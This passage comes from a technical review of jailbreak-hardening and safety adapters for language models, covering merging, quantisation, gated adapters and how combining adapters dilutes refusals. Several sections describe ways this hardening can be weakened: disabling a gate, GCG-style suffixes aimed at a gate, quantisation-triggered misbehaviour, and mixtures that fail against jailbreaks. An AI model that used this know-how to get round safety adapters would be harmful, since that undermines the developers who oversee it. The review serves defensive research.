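A user can also attach an adapter to the wrong model. The calculation W₀ + BA only requires the matrices to have the same shape, and those of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B do. LLM-LAT's adapters are for Llama-3-8B and Meta-SecAlign-8B is for Llama-3.1-8B, but the calculation would still work if someone swapped them, producing a model that neither developer had tested. A configuration file can help identify the right model, but the one that abhayesian published names the underlying model and leaves the revision field empty, so it would not distinguish between two versions that Meta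 had released under that name. A developer can prevent this ambiguity by recording the exact revision and the checksums of the underlying model's files.

### Rounding when weights are merged

Developers usually store merged weights in bfloat16, a 2-byte number format with eight significant binary digits. The gaps between representable values grow with the size of the number. Between 1/64 and 1/32, a range that includes 0.02, neighbouring values are 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012, apart. If an update adds 0.00005 to a weight near 0.02, the sum is less than halfway to the next value, so it rounds back to the original weight and the update is lost. An update of 0.00007 is more than halfway, so the weight moves by the full 0.00012, about 1.7 times as much as intended.

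Rounding affects small weights less. Adjacent bfloat16 values near 0.001 are only about 0.000008 apart, so an update of 0.00005 is kept almost intact. In general, rounding to bfloat16 erases any update smaller than about 0.2% of the weight it changes.

A separate adapter largely avoids this problem because the software adds up the effects of all the small updates before combining the total with the original layer's output. In an artificial example, 4,096 inputs, all equal to 1, feed one output. Half of the weights are near 0.02 and half near −0.02, so the original output is about zero. An adapter that adds 0.00005 to each weight raises the output by about 0.2. Merging in bfloat16 rounds away every update, so the output stays at about zero.

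Real updates vary in size, so rounding during the merge removes some, enlarges others and leaves many nearly unchanged. The effect on refusals may well be small, but the developer should repeat the jailbreak and over-refusal tests on the merged file, because tests with the adapter attached don't measure that effect. Saving the merged file at 4 bytes per parameter would avoid most of the rounding but double the file's size to about 32 GB.

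### Quantisation of hardened models

Many users then quantise the model to compress it, storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, an eight-billion-parameter model shrinks to roughly 4 GB, and each weight can take only 16 values before scaling. These values are far coarser than bfloat16, so quantisation could plausibly damage a small correction such as a safety adapter.

*MIXAT* includes a test of this on Zephyr-7B. The researchers trained adapters with the model either in 4-bit form or unquantised, then attacked the resulting models with seven methods. The table gives the share of 40 harmful requests on which at least one attack succeeded.

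| Hardening | 4-bit in training and testing | 4-bit in testing only | No quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 67.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| MIXAT | 15.0% | 15.0% | 22.5% |

The paper concludes that quantisation slightly improves robustness and slightly lowers capability. The evidence for better robustness is weak. Quantising a model after training (compare the last two columns) changed the result by only one request for CAT and three for MIXAT, whereas repeating the attacks on a single CAT model gave results ranging from 40% to 70% on the same measure. CAT's first two figures differ more, but they come from two separately trained adapters, so chance in training may explain part of the gap. It is safer to conclude that 4-bit quantisation did not visibly undo the hardening. The loss of capability was also small, with MIXAT scoring 57.9% on the MMLU exam unquantised and 56.3% after quantisation.

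*MIXAT* trains its adapters on a 4-bit model by default, so A and B learn to correct the rounded weights. Users could easily attach such an adapter to the ordinary 16-bit model, whose weights are slightly different, but the table has no results for that case. The table also doesn't distinguish between quantising only the underlying model, with the adapter kept at higher precision, and merging first and then quantising the sum. Merging first is the harsher test because the update must also survive rounding to 4 bits.

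Precision can also change without the developer's involvement. Featherless lists LLM-LAT's full model in FP8, a format with 8 bits per weight. *MIXAT* cites work by Egashira and colleagues on attackers who prepare a model to behave safely at full precision but harmfully once quantised, and therefore recommends testing the quantised version before release. The same advice applies to a host that quantises someone else's hardened model.

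### Safety policy patching

The smallest of these forms doesn't change the model's weights. Arif and colleagues call it safety policy patching, by analogy with the small fixes that software companies release between major versions. The patch is a set of 50 vectors that the software places before the vectors representing the prompt's words. The patch vectors need not correspond to any words. For Llama-2-7B, each has 4,096 entries, so the patch has 204,800 parameters, or about 0.003% of the model. At 4 bytes per parameter, it would fit in a 0.8 MB file.

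Training requires a safer reference model's answers but not its weights. The first stage adjusts P so that the original model imitates those answers. The second stage uses direct preference optimisation, with the reference model's answer as preferred and the original model's answer as rejected. For harmful requests, Arif and colleagues kept only pairs in which an automatic judge, LlamaGuard-3, marked the preferred answer safe and the rejected answer unsafe. The reference model can come from another model family. In one experiment, a detoxified version of Aya-23 supplied the answers for patching Llama-2 and Llama-3.

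Arif and colleagues compared a patch with LoRA on Llama-2-7B. The task was to reduce toxic language, which is different from resisting jailbreaks.

| Method | Parameters | Training time | Added inference cost | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40.0 million | 2.32 hours | 24.0% | 73.08% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 2.00 hours | 22.5% | 69.23% |
| Policy patch | 0.2 million | 1.70 hours | 2.5% | 69.23% |

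The paper emphasises that the patch has about 200 times fewer parameters than LoRA, but that comparison is with a rank-16 adapter. The patch has about 12 times fewer parameters than the rank-1 adapter, which achieved exactly the same reduction. The patch is also faster only if the LoRA adapter is kept separate, because a merged adapter adds no inference overhead, while a prefix always takes up 50 positions.

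The researchers patched 4-bit versions of Gemma2-9B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B that complied too readily with harmful requests. They used 320 requests from HarmBench and report attack success rates comparable to those of the safer reference models. They also report that the patched models were as resistant as the reference models to PAIR, GCG-style attacks and a collection of human-written jailbreaks, all of which fully compromised the unpatched models. These results are encouraging, but a patch trained to imitate a reference model will probably inherit its weaknesses, and the unpatched models were easy to improve on.

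*MIXAT*'s tests of related defences give reason for caution. RPO and PAT each optimise a short defensive text that is added to each prompt. On Llama3-8B, at least one attack succeeded on 90% of requests with no defence, 100% with the published RPO text and 72.5% with the published PAT text. PAT reduced the success of direct requests from 25% to 5%, but human-written jailbreaks still worked 60% of the time. Policy patches use freely adjustable vectors instead of text and could do better, though neither paper compares them directly with RPO or PAT.

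Patches for different problems also combined poorly. On Llama-2-7B, a patch against toxicity reduced the share of prompts that produced toxic text from 100% to 43%. Averaging it with a patch against gender bias brought the share back to 100%. Placing a second trained patch after the first gave 83%, even though the second was trained partly on examples from the first task. Retraining a single patch on both tasks in turn worked better, giving 58%. The paper's conclusion that simple concatenation produces patches for several risks is therefore too optimistic.

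The model works without the patch, so a programmer can forget to include it, which is also the main practical weakness of a separate adapter. The patch also needs software that accepts vectors as input, which an ordinary text-only chat interface does not. But when a vendor's customers run the model on their own machines, a file of under a megabyte is much easier to send them than a new 16 GB model, and they can apply it without changing the weights they already have.

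## Changing the adapter's strength

Operators can adjust a safety adapter's strength by multiplying its update, ΔW = (α/r)BA, by a factor λ. Values between 0 and 1 make the update smaller than its trained size, and values above 1 make it larger. Each value gives a different compromise between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. They can use one value for every prompt or let software pick a value for each prompt.

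### One strength for every prompt

*MIXAT* tests two adapters for Zephyr-7B, one trained with CAT and one with MIXAT, at strengths of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. Attack success fell as strength rose, and fell faster for the MIXAT adapter. Between 0 and 1, usefulness scores dropped little, and a few rose slightly. Above 1, both models became much less useful because they refused too many harmless requests. For the MIXAT adapter, strengths from 0.5 to 1 gave good robustness with little loss of usefulness.

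The paper plots the results of this sweep as curves. Its main table gives exact figures for the undefended model (λ = 0) and for adapters at their training strength. All figures are percentages. MT-Bench tests open-ended conversation.

| Zephyr-7B | At least one attack succeeds | PAIR | GCG | XSTest prompts answered | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 98.8 | 56.2 | 61.4 |
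| Released CAT adapter, λ = 1 | 70.0 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 50.8 | 54.8 | 55.5 |
| MIXAT adapter, λ = 1 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 74.0 | 55.8 | 54.3 |

The change between these ends looks gradual, but the experiment is too imprecise to show that it is smooth. It used only 40 requests, and scores vary most across repeated attacks when a model is moderately robust, as models tend to be at reduced adapter strength. A real dip or bump between two neighbouring strengths would be hard to tell from noise.

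Slides for *MIXAT* describe these extra trade-offs as available "practically for no cost". That is true of training but not of testing. According to the paper, running GCG on 240 requests would take six days per model on one A100 graphics processor, or about a day for the usual 40. Training the MIXAT adapter took about four hours on two A100s. Testing all seven strengths with GCG on the usual 40 requests would therefore use roughly twenty times as much processor time as the training did.

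The trade-off also appears in adapters trained without any attacks. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, trained one LoRA on synthetic documents based on Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They trained a second on similar documents without the ethical content and subtracted it from the first. On Qwen3.5-4B, a small chat model, raising the strength of the resulting adapter improved the defence and lowered compliance with harmless requests along a fairly predictable curve. At a strength of 1, adapters of this kind raised over-refusal by 10 to 18 percentage points.

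### Why behaviour does not follow λ in proportion

Doubling λ doubles the update in each layer, but it doesn't double the effect on the network. In a simplified network of two layers with nothing between them, the output for an input x is

(W₂ + λΔ₂)(W₁ + λΔ₁)x = W₂W₁x + λ(Δ₂W₁ + W₂Δ₁)x + λ²Δ₂Δ₁x.

The last term appears because the second layer's update acts on an input that the first layer's update has changed. At λ = 0.5 this term is a quarter of its trained size, and at λ = 1.5 it is 2.25 times that size. A real model has dozens of layers with non-linear steps between them, so the interactions are more complicated. They can grow quickly when λ is above 1, a range not covered in training.

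*LARA* (2026) reports a related effect for small modules that correct a model's activations instead of its weights. As the strength rose from 0 to 1, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, moved steadily from its original value to its trained one. Above 1, six modules spread through the network overshot, while a single module degraded gradually.

A second reason is how the software selects words from the model's probabilities. Suppose that, for one jailbreak, the log-odds of opening with a refusal are −4 + 6λ. The probability of a refusal is 2% at λ = 0, 27% at 0.5, 62% at 0.75 and 88% at 1. If the software always takes the more probable opening, the response flips from compliance to refusal at λ = 2/3. Other jailbreaks flip at other strengths, so the average refusal rate over many prompts can change gradually even though the response to each prompt changes abruptly. Half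 strength may block some jailbreaks completely and leave others working as well as before.

An operator therefore has to choose λ by testing. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026), which is not about safety, describes a cautious rule for choosing the strength of LoRA updates. The rule tests strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on a separate set of calibration examples. It selects the largest strength for which a statistical upper bound on regressions stays within 10%, both at that strength and at every smaller one tested, or 0 if none passes. It chose full strength for 17 of 24 trained models, 0.75 for six and 0.5 for one. On average, choosing the strength for each model scored only 0.38 points better than using 0.75 for all of them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A version for safety adapters would need limits on both attack success and over-refusal, since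 a larger λ tends to reduce the first but increase the second.

### A strength chosen for each prompt

With a fixed λ, a question about algebra passes through the same altered weights as a jailbreak. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a classifier that reads the model's activations and turns on an adapter only for prompts it judges unsafe. The adapter leaves the model's weights unchanged and produces its own next-word scores, which the software can use in place of the model's or blend with them.

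On Zephyr-7B, an ordinary LoRA that was always active cut the StrongREJECT harm score from 0.58 to 0.04, but also lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.07 to 6.37 out of 10. One of the switched adapters reached the same harm score and lowered MT-Bench only to 6.89. Krishna and colleagues suggested replacing the switch with a smooth function of the classifier's output, so that the adapter would have intermediate strength when a prompt's classification is uncertain.

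*CLEAR* (2026) applies a continuous strength of this kind to a LoRA adapter. The software first runs the prompt through the model with the adapter off and averages the activations from three middle and late layers. A small network called the gate turns this average into a score g between 0 and 1. The software then processes the prompt again and writes the answer using

W = W₀ + g(x)ΔW

in every adapted matrix, so g(x) takes the place of λ for the prompt x. All the adapted matrices share one score, which stays the same until the answer ends. The adapter has rank 8 and covers only the query and value matrices. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct it has 3.41 million parameters, and the gate adds about 2.1 million.

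The gate and the adapter train together on 261,559 examples from WildJailbreak, slightly more than half of them harmful. The collection includes harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks, which get extra weight in the gate's loss along with harmful prompts in disguise. A further loss compares a harmful prompt u with a harmless prompt s:

L_pair = max{0, m − (g_u − g_s)}.

The gate's loss penalises it unless the harmful prompt scores higher than the harmless one by at least the margin m. The adapter is trained only on harmful prompts paired with safe responses. Unlike the losses in latent adversarial training and CAT, the adapter's loss has no term for ordinary conversations, so the gate has to stop the adapter from affecting them.

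### How much the gate helps

*CLEAR* compares the gated adapter with full fine-tuning and with an always-active LoRA of the same rank, trained on the same examples. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. Each figure is the median percentage from three runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Method | HarmBench ASR | Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
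| Original model | 32.25 | 88.50 | 2.80 | 75.06 | 66.76 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.00 | 94.00 | 10.80 | 66.34 | 63.86 |
| Always-active LoRA | 0.00 | 82.50 | 6.40 | 66.72 | 64.18 |
| CLEAR | 0.50 | 92.50 | 4.80 | 73.46 | 63.62 |

The attack success rate fell from 32.25% to 0.50%, but the gate does not explain the drop, because the always-active adapter reached zero. The test also appears to send the HarmBench requests without turning them into jailbreaks. It therefore measures refusal of plain harmful requests and does not show how well CLEAR would resist PAIR or GCG.

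CLEAR's GSM8K score is the better evidence for gating, at 6.7 points above the always-active LoRA's and 7.1 above full fine-tuning's. But CLEAR has the lowest MMLU score of the four. The adapter must have been partly active on at least some MMLU questions, because CLEAR would have matched the original model if the gate had scored them all near zero. On Gemma-2-2B, a smaller Google model, CLEAR kept 3.4 points more on GSM8K than the always-active LoRA, but it refused 9.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 4.4% for the LoRA.

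An always-active adapter need not lower benchmark scores as much as this baseline did. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a LoRA with no gate and kept their models' reasoning scores close to the original level. Mou and colleagues mostly did the same for mathematics in ordinary chat models. *CLEAR* also includes a circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B in its comparison, which scored 76.35% on GSM8K, above the original model, though its HarmBench attack success rate was 15.5%. The baseline's eight-point loss may be partly due to its training data or settings.

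The comparison also lacks an ungated adapter at reduced strength, such as λ = 0.5. A fixed intermediate strength might have done nearly as well, because the gate separates prompts less sharply than the description suggests. On Qwen2.5 chat models, the average gate score was only 0.09 higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones at 0.5 billion parameters, and 0.24 higher at 7 billion. The smallest model's attack success rate still fell from 22.5% to 0.25%, and its GSM8K score rose slightly.

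Ablations on Gemma, which remove one part of the method at a time, show that the gate's training matters. When the gate was trained with only the basic classification loss, attack success rose from zero to 3.25% and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 9.6% to 14.4%. Letting the gate read one layer instead of three cut the GSM8K score from 41.93% to 34.42%. But the three-layer gate in that test refused 14.4% of harmless prompts, while what seems to be the same design refused 9.6% in the main results, so the smaller differences between variants may be chance.

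### Hard cases for a gate

A harmful prompt with a score near zero meets little more than the underlying model's own refusals. For a gate that works as a plain switch, the overall attack success rate is

ASR = m·a₀ + (1 − m)·a₁,

where m is the share of harmful prompts that the gate misses, a₀ is the success rate on those prompts with the adapter off, and a₁ is the success rate on the rest with it on. If the gate misses 5% of a set of jailbreaks, and these succeed 90% of the time against the underlying model, they alone add 4.5 points. The missed prompts may well be the most dangerous ones. The gate reads the underlying model's activations, so wording that hides the harm from the model could also hide it from the gate.

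*CLEAR* tests part of this problem by counting how many safe and unsafe XSTest prompts its gate scores above 0.5. The gate separated the two groups better than Meta's PromptGuard detector did, partly because PromptGuard is designed to detect prompt injection, as the paper acknowledges. However, XSTest's unsafe prompts are direct questions rather than jailbreaks, and *CLEAR* acknowledges that unfamiliar jailbreaks may get low scores and bypass the adapter.

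A conversation can also turn harmful after the gate has produced its score. *CLEAR* calculates g from the user's words before the answer begins and does not update it during the answer. An operator could calculate a new score after each message, but whenever the score changed, the software would have to reprocess the earlier messages, because their stored results depend on the old strength. The paper covers only single exchanges and lists multi-turn attacks as out of scope.

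Lowet and Kurzeja tested adapters at a fixed strength against multi-turn attacks. Their difference adapters raised the rate of successful defence by about 30 percentage points against two methods that steer a conversation step by step towards a harmful request. They also propose that a monitor could raise the strength during a suspicious session. They measured the trade-off at different strengths but did not test such a monitor.

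An attacker with a copy of the weights could also target the gate directly by searching, as GCG does, for a suffix that lowers g while making the harmful answer more likely. *CLEAR* does not report such an attack. Its closest test uses 100 harmful requests and shifts Gemma's activations towards answers that begin with agreement. This attack succeeded 0% of the time at the embedding layer, 7.1% at the middle layer and 18.4% at the final layer, compared with 54%, 48% and 31% for the always-active LoRA.

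Those results do not show that the gate resists attack. The search optimised for a harmful answer and had no explicit goal of lowering g. CLEAR also had a defence that pulls activations back towards those of harmless prompts, more strongly when the gate score is high, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from the gate's.

### Gated adapters and merged weights

A developer can merge an adapter at any fixed strength λ by saving W₀ + λΔW. A gated adapter has no single set of merged weights, because the gate value g(x) changes from prompt to prompt. Merging it requires fixing g at a constant, which applies the adapter at the same strength to every prompt, or at full strength if g = 1.

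The developer therefore has to distribute A and B together with the gate and the code that runs the two passes. Ordinary LoRA software, given only A and B, would apply the update at full strength to every prompt. This would probably cause over-refusal, because this adapter never learned to respond normally to harmless prompts. Since the gate is only a number that the software calculates, a weight holder can turn the adapter off by setting the gate to 0.

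## What happens to refusal when safety and task adapters are combined

Operators who want a model to resist jailbreaks and do a particular job well can apply a safety adapter and a task adapter together. The combination may weaken the safety adapter's effect so much that the model answers harmful requests again, or several updates that favour refusal may add up until the model refuses harmless requests too. The outcome depends on the combination method, the strength of each adapter and what the task adapter has learned.

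### The arithmetic of combining adapters

Let ΔWₛ be the safety adapter's update to a layer and ΔWₜ the task adapter's, each including its own scaling constant α/r. The simplest method adds both to the original weights at full strength. A weighted combination first multiplies each update by its own strength, λₛ or λₜ. If the strengths add up to 1, the result is a weighted average of the updates. Averaging keeps the total change from growing with the number of adapters, but it runs the safety adapter below the strength its developer tested.

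Concatenation gives exactly the same weights and keeps the result in adapter form. The software places the two B matrices side by side and stacks the two A matrices on top of each other, so that the product is

[λₛBₛ  λₜBₜ] × [Aₛ above Aₜ] = λₛBₛAₛ + λₜBₜAₜ.

Concatenating two adapters adds their ranks, so adapters of rank 64 and 32 make one of rank 96, and the new file is about as large as the two originals together. The software must first multiply each adapter's B matrix by its α/r, because the combined file has only one α. Some papers abbreviate concatenation as CAT, which is also an abbreviation for continuous adversarial training, an unrelated method.

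A similar-looking shortcut gives a different answer. Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *LoRI*, work out what happens when software mixes the B matrices and the A matrices separately and multiplies the results. For two adapters at half strength, leaving out the scaling constants, the product is

(½Bₛ + ½Bₜ)(½Aₛ + ½Aₜ) = ¼BₛAₛ + ¼BₜAₜ + ¼BₛAₜ + ¼BₜAₛ.

Each original update has a quarter of its trained strength instead of half. The products BₛAₜ and BₜAₛ are cross-terms that neither developer trained. BₛAₜ responds to the input features the task adapter learned to detect and makes the output changes the safety adapter learned, so a mathematics problem could trigger part of a refusal. BₜAₛ does the reverse. Multiplying the matrices by the square roots of the strengths would restore the original updates to half strength but would not remove the cross-terms.

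The cross-terms also depend on how an adapter's update is split into B and A, which is arbitrary. In a simplified example where every matrix is a single number, the safety adapter has B = 3 and A = 1, and the task adapter has B = 1 and A = −1. Their products are 3 and −1, which average to 1. Averaging the factors first gives 2 × 0 = 0, so the combined adapter does nothing. The same safety adapter could be stored as B = 1 and A = 3. Its product would still be 3 and it would behave identically on its own, but averaging the factors would give 1 × 1 = 1. Concatenation avoids this problem because it never multiplies one adapter's B by another's A.

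TIES is meant to remove conflicts between adapters instead of adding all their values together. It deletes the smallest values in each adapter, chooses the dominant sign at each position and averages only the values that have that sign. If three adapters have the values 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 at one position, TIES drops the −0.2 and averages the other two to get 0.2. A lone safety adapter among several task adapters could lose many of its values this way. DARE, a related method, deletes values at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

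### A toy refusal score

As an invented example of how the adapters' strengths affect refusal, suppose the model refuses when a single number is positive and complies when it is negative. For a jailbreak that works on the underlying model, the number starts at −1. At full strength, the safety adapter adds 3, and the task adapter subtracts 1 because its training rewarded helpful answers.

| Combination | Score for the jailbreak | Response |
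|---|---|---|
| Sum | −1 + 3 − 1 = +1 | Refuses |
| Half of each | −1 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 0 | On the boundary |
| 0.3 safety, 0.7 task | −1 + 0.9 − 0.7 = −0.8 | Complies |

With these numbers, an average blocks the jailbreak only if the safety adapter has more than half of the total weight. But a plainly harmful request that starts at +2 still scores +2.2 in the 0.3/0.7 mixture, so the model refuses it. This mixture would therefore pass a test that used only plainly harmful requests, even though it fails against the jailbreak.

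Stacking safety adapters can instead make the model refuse harmless prompts. A harmless prompt starts at −4, and one safety adapter raises it to −1, so the model still answers. A second adapter of the same kind raises it to +2, and the model refuses. An operator might reasonably load two such adapters, for example one against jailbreaks and another against prompt injection.

The updates in real adapters interact from layer to layer, so two adapters can reinforce or weaken each other. This example leaves out those interactions because it treats each adapter as adding a fixed amount to a score.

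### Dilution in a four-way merge

Zhang and colleagues trained four adapters for Llama-3-8B and four for Mistral-7B, then combined each set of four into one. In each set, three adapters covered language understanding, school mathematics and programming, and the fourth was a safety adapter trained on ordinary instructions plus 2,000 safety examples. They measured safety as the share of harmful requests in the HEx-PHI test set that the model refused. They appear to have used the pre-trained versions of both models instead of the chat versions, so most of the refusals probably came from the safety adapter.

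The paper also proposes LoRI, an adapter meant to combine better. LoRI fixes each A matrix at its random starting values and trains only B. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent random directions are almost perpendicular, so two LoRI updates overlap very little. One version also keeps 90% of the entries in B at zero.

The table gives percentages for Llama-3-8B in the first four columns of figures and for Mistral-7B in the last. "Factor mixing" is the shortcut with cross-terms. Every adapter in the combinations shown had a strength of 0.4.

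| Method | Language | Mathematics | Code | Harmful requests refused | Refused, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, each adapter alone | 87.1 | 64.4 | 34.7 | 91.6 | 91.9 |
| LoRA, concatenation | 85.0 | 57.8 | 13.0 | 84.4 | 75.6 |
| LoRA, factor mixing | 84.8 | 54.1 | 14.2 | 79.4 | 76.6 |
| LoRA, TIES | 72.6 | 24.0 | 32.5 | 77.8 | 81.9 |
| LoRA, DARE | 79.1 | 48.9 | 34.1 | 74.1 | 83.4 |
| LoRI, each adapter alone | 87.3 | 63.2 | 43.2 | 92.8 | 94.7 |
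| LoRI, concatenation | 83.2 | 55.8 | 40.5 | 86.6 | 83.8 |

Every combination refused fewer harmful requests than the safety adapter did alone. The losses look larger when measured by the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse. On Llama-3, that share rose from 8.4% with the ordinary safety adapter alone to 15.6% after concatenation. On Mistral, it tripled from 8.1% to 24.4%.

No method of combining ordinary LoRA adapters was reliably best for safety. Among these methods, DARE had the lowest refusal rate on Llama-3 but the highest on Mistral. LoRI with concatenation had a higher rate than all of them on both models, though it beat DARE by only 0.4 points on Mistral. LoRI's advantage comes from how the adapters are trained, so an operator cannot easily apply LoRI to adapters already published by others.

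Worst-task retention, the smallest share of its pre-merge score that any skill keeps after merging, reveals serious failures that an average over the four skills would hide. When LoRA adapters were merged by concatenation on Llama-3, language understanding kept 98% of its score and refusal kept 92%, but programming kept only 37%. The safety adapter did not cause this drop, because the programming score was also 13.0 when Zhang and colleagues combined the other three adapters without it. On Mistral, refusal was the worst-retained skill under concatenation, at 82%. LoRI's worst figure was 88% on both models, for mathematics on Llama-3 and for refusal on Mistral. TIES kept 89% of the refusal score on Mistral but only 36% of the language score.

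Retention can also make safety look better than it is. On Llama-3, keeping 92% of the refusal rate meant nearly twice as many harmful answers. Refusal therefore needs its own minimum rather than being counted as one more skill.

The experiment does not show how much of the loss comes from conflict between adapters, because it did not test the safety adapter alone at a strength of 0.4. The adapter might have refused fewer requests at that strength even without another adapter present. Factor mixing should weaken it further, because under the paper's formula a weight of 0.4 scales each adapter's own update by 0.16. The tests also used plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks, and did not measure over-refusal. The toy example suggests that a mixture can do well on plain requests after losing most of its margin against jailbreaks.

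Zhang and colleagues conclude that merging is not enough where safety requirements are strict. They recommend training the safety adapter first and then continuing to train it on the task. Ordinary LoRA forgot much of its safety training this way, most severely after training on about 170,000 language-understanding examples. The sparse version of LoRI preserved refusals best. But this procedure produces a single adapter for both refusals and the task, so the operator can no longer update the safety part separately.

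### A sharp change between 0.3 and 0.4

Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, tested a harder pairing on Llama-2-7B-chat. They trained the task adapter on 30 examples in which the model plays a character that obeys every instruction, and this training alone made the model much more willing to answer harmful requests. They trained the safety adapter on 10 to 30 harmful prompts paired with refusals, some blunt and others explaining the problem more conversationally. When they left out the conversational refusals, the adapter made the model reject ordinary prompts too.

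The researchers concatenated the two adapters, giving the safety adapter a strength of λ and the task adapter a strength of 1 − λ. GPT-4 rated the answers to HEx-PHI's harmful requests from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

| Safety strength λ | Task strength | Average harmfulness | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.16 | 44.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.12 | 44.0% |
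| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.97 | 40.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.64 | 32.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.14 | 2.0% |

Raising the safety strength from 0 to 0.3 removed about a quarter of the most harmful answers, and raising it to 0.4 removed nearly all the rest. This resembles the toy score, where a small change in the mixture can switch the response to a request from compliance to refusal. The switch happens at a different point here, and that point would probably move again with another task adapter. An operator who copied λ = 0.3 from a pairing where it worked could end up with a model that still complies with harmful requests.

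At λ = 0.4, the model kept its score on the MMLU exam but refused too many harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Gudipudi and colleagues consider λ = 0.3 more balanced, although almost a third of the answers at that setting still received the worst harm rating. Neither setting noticeably changed the quality of 64 news summaries, whose precision score was 0.924 with the task adapter alone, 0.923 at λ = 0.3 and 0.928 at λ = 0.4.

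The safety adapter may not account for the whole improvement, because each increase in λ also weakened the task adapter, which was the source of the harmful behaviour. The reported comparison does not include a model with the task adapter at 0.6 and no safety adapter, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from this weakening. When Gudipudi and colleagues kept the task adapter at full strength, the MMLU score fell as they strengthened the safety adapter.

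GPT-4, which graded the answers, sometimes rated one as harmful because it opened with the obedient character's promise to comply, even when the model then refused. This would exaggerate the harm at low values of λ. The over-refusal test used only 50 prompts from XSTest, which also supplied training examples for both adapters, so the model may have already seen some of the test prompts. The experiment covers only one model and a task adapter that few operators would choose. It is still a useful warning of how suddenly a mixture's behavior can change, but it does not establish 0.4 as a safe setting.

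### Excess when several adapters favour refusal

He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) ran into the opposite problem in *LOCKET*, where they designed a system for companies that sell access to individual skills, such as mathematics or writing database queries. Each skill has an adapter that makes the model refuse requests requiring that skill. When a customer logs in, the server combines the adapters for all the skills the customer has not paid for and attaches the result to the model.

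The rank-64 adapters lock skills and do not target harmful requests, but their training uses the same latent adversarial method as Sheshadri and colleagues' jailbreak hardening, including the KL penalty, with useful answers in place of harmful ones. Of the experiments described here, this one therefore comes closest to showing the effect of combining several jailbreak-hardening adapters.

When He and colleagues combined the adapters with existing methods, the model also refused requests for skills that should have stayed available. In the worst cases it answered every prompt with "Sorry, sorry, ...". They attribute this to all the adapters strengthening the same tendency to refuse. Each KL penalty had limited the side effects of one adapter, but training had not limited the adapters' combined effect.

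Their remedy limits the spectral norm of the combined update, which is the most that a matrix can stretch any input vector. For each layer, the software finds the largest spectral norm of any single adapter and multiplies it by a setting τ between 0 and 1:

limit = τ × max over i of ‖ΔWᵢ‖₂.

It then adds the adapters that the customer's account requires. If the sum M exceeds the limit, the software shrinks the whole matrix:

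M ← M × limit / ‖M‖₂.

This amounts to choosing an adapter strength separately for each layer. Suppose three adapters each contribute 2 along a shared direction that produces refusals and 1 along a private direction, and all these directions are perpendicular. Their sum has 6 along the shared direction and 1 along each private one. With τ = 0.8 the limit is 1.6, so clipping multiplies the whole sum by 1.6/6, or about 0.27. The push towards refusal falls to 1.6, close to the 2 from a single adapter, but each private part falls to 0.27. If the private parts help the model recognise which requests to refuse, clipping weakens that help while removing the excess push towards refusal.

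He and colleagues tested the method most thoroughly on DeepSeek-7B-Math, a mathematics model. They locked three of four skills at a time and measured accuracy on the fourth. They scored summaries and database queries by overlap with a reference answer.

| Skill left available | Original model | Clipped combination |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Database queries | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Summaries | 0.23 | 0.24 |
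| MMLU | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Accuracy on the locked skills was zero in every case. Of the eight other methods compared, seven reduced the available skill to zero or nearly zero. The eighth, a mixture of DARE and TIES, kept the available skill near its original level but failed to lock the others, whose average scores stayed between 0.29 and 0.48. The comparison leaves out the most obvious alternative, a plain sum multiplied by one fixed strength, so it does not show that the limit for each layer is necessary.

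On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, clipping also locked every chosen skill, but performance dropped on some skills that were left available. Locking database queries and MMLU together lowered the mathematics score from 0.28 to 0.21. He et al. attribute such losses to the mathematics questions in MMLU. Jailbreak hardening has a similar problem with harmless questions that look dangerous, because they share features with the requests the adapter should refuse.

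Problems returned as more skills were locked. With seven of eight skills locked on DeepSeek-7B-Math, the model still answered some locked questions, scoring 0.10 on law and 0.11 on psychology. Its score on philosophy, the only unlocked skill, fell from 0.49 to 0.34. The combination therefore refused too little on locked skills and too much on the unlocked one. No single value of τ can fix both faults, because changing it strengthens or weakens all refusals together.

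The system also needs a lot of tuning. The best τ ranged from 0.45 to 0.9, depending on the model and the set of locked skills. He et al. chose these values using 100 examples from each test set, so the final scores may be slightly higher than they would be on new questions.

Many-shot prompts, GCG and two methods that use another language model to search for jailbreaks each succeeded at most 5% of the time. But the researchers tested these attacks only on models with one locked skill. They argue that a prompt that beats one lock would also beat it when it is combined with others. Even if that is true, a prompt that fails against a single lock could succeed against the combination, because clipping may leave each adapter weaker than it was alone. The tests therefore do not show that combined adapters keep their jailbreak resistance.

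### Removing the overlap with a task adapter

*Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang et al., 2026) presents Buffer and Reinforce, a method for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, which may contain harmful examples. A buffer adapter makes the model comply with harmful requests while the customer's task adapter is training. Since the model already complies, the task adapter learns little from the harmful examples. The company then removes the buffer adapter and adds a safety adapter that it trained in advance to restore refusals in the compliant model.

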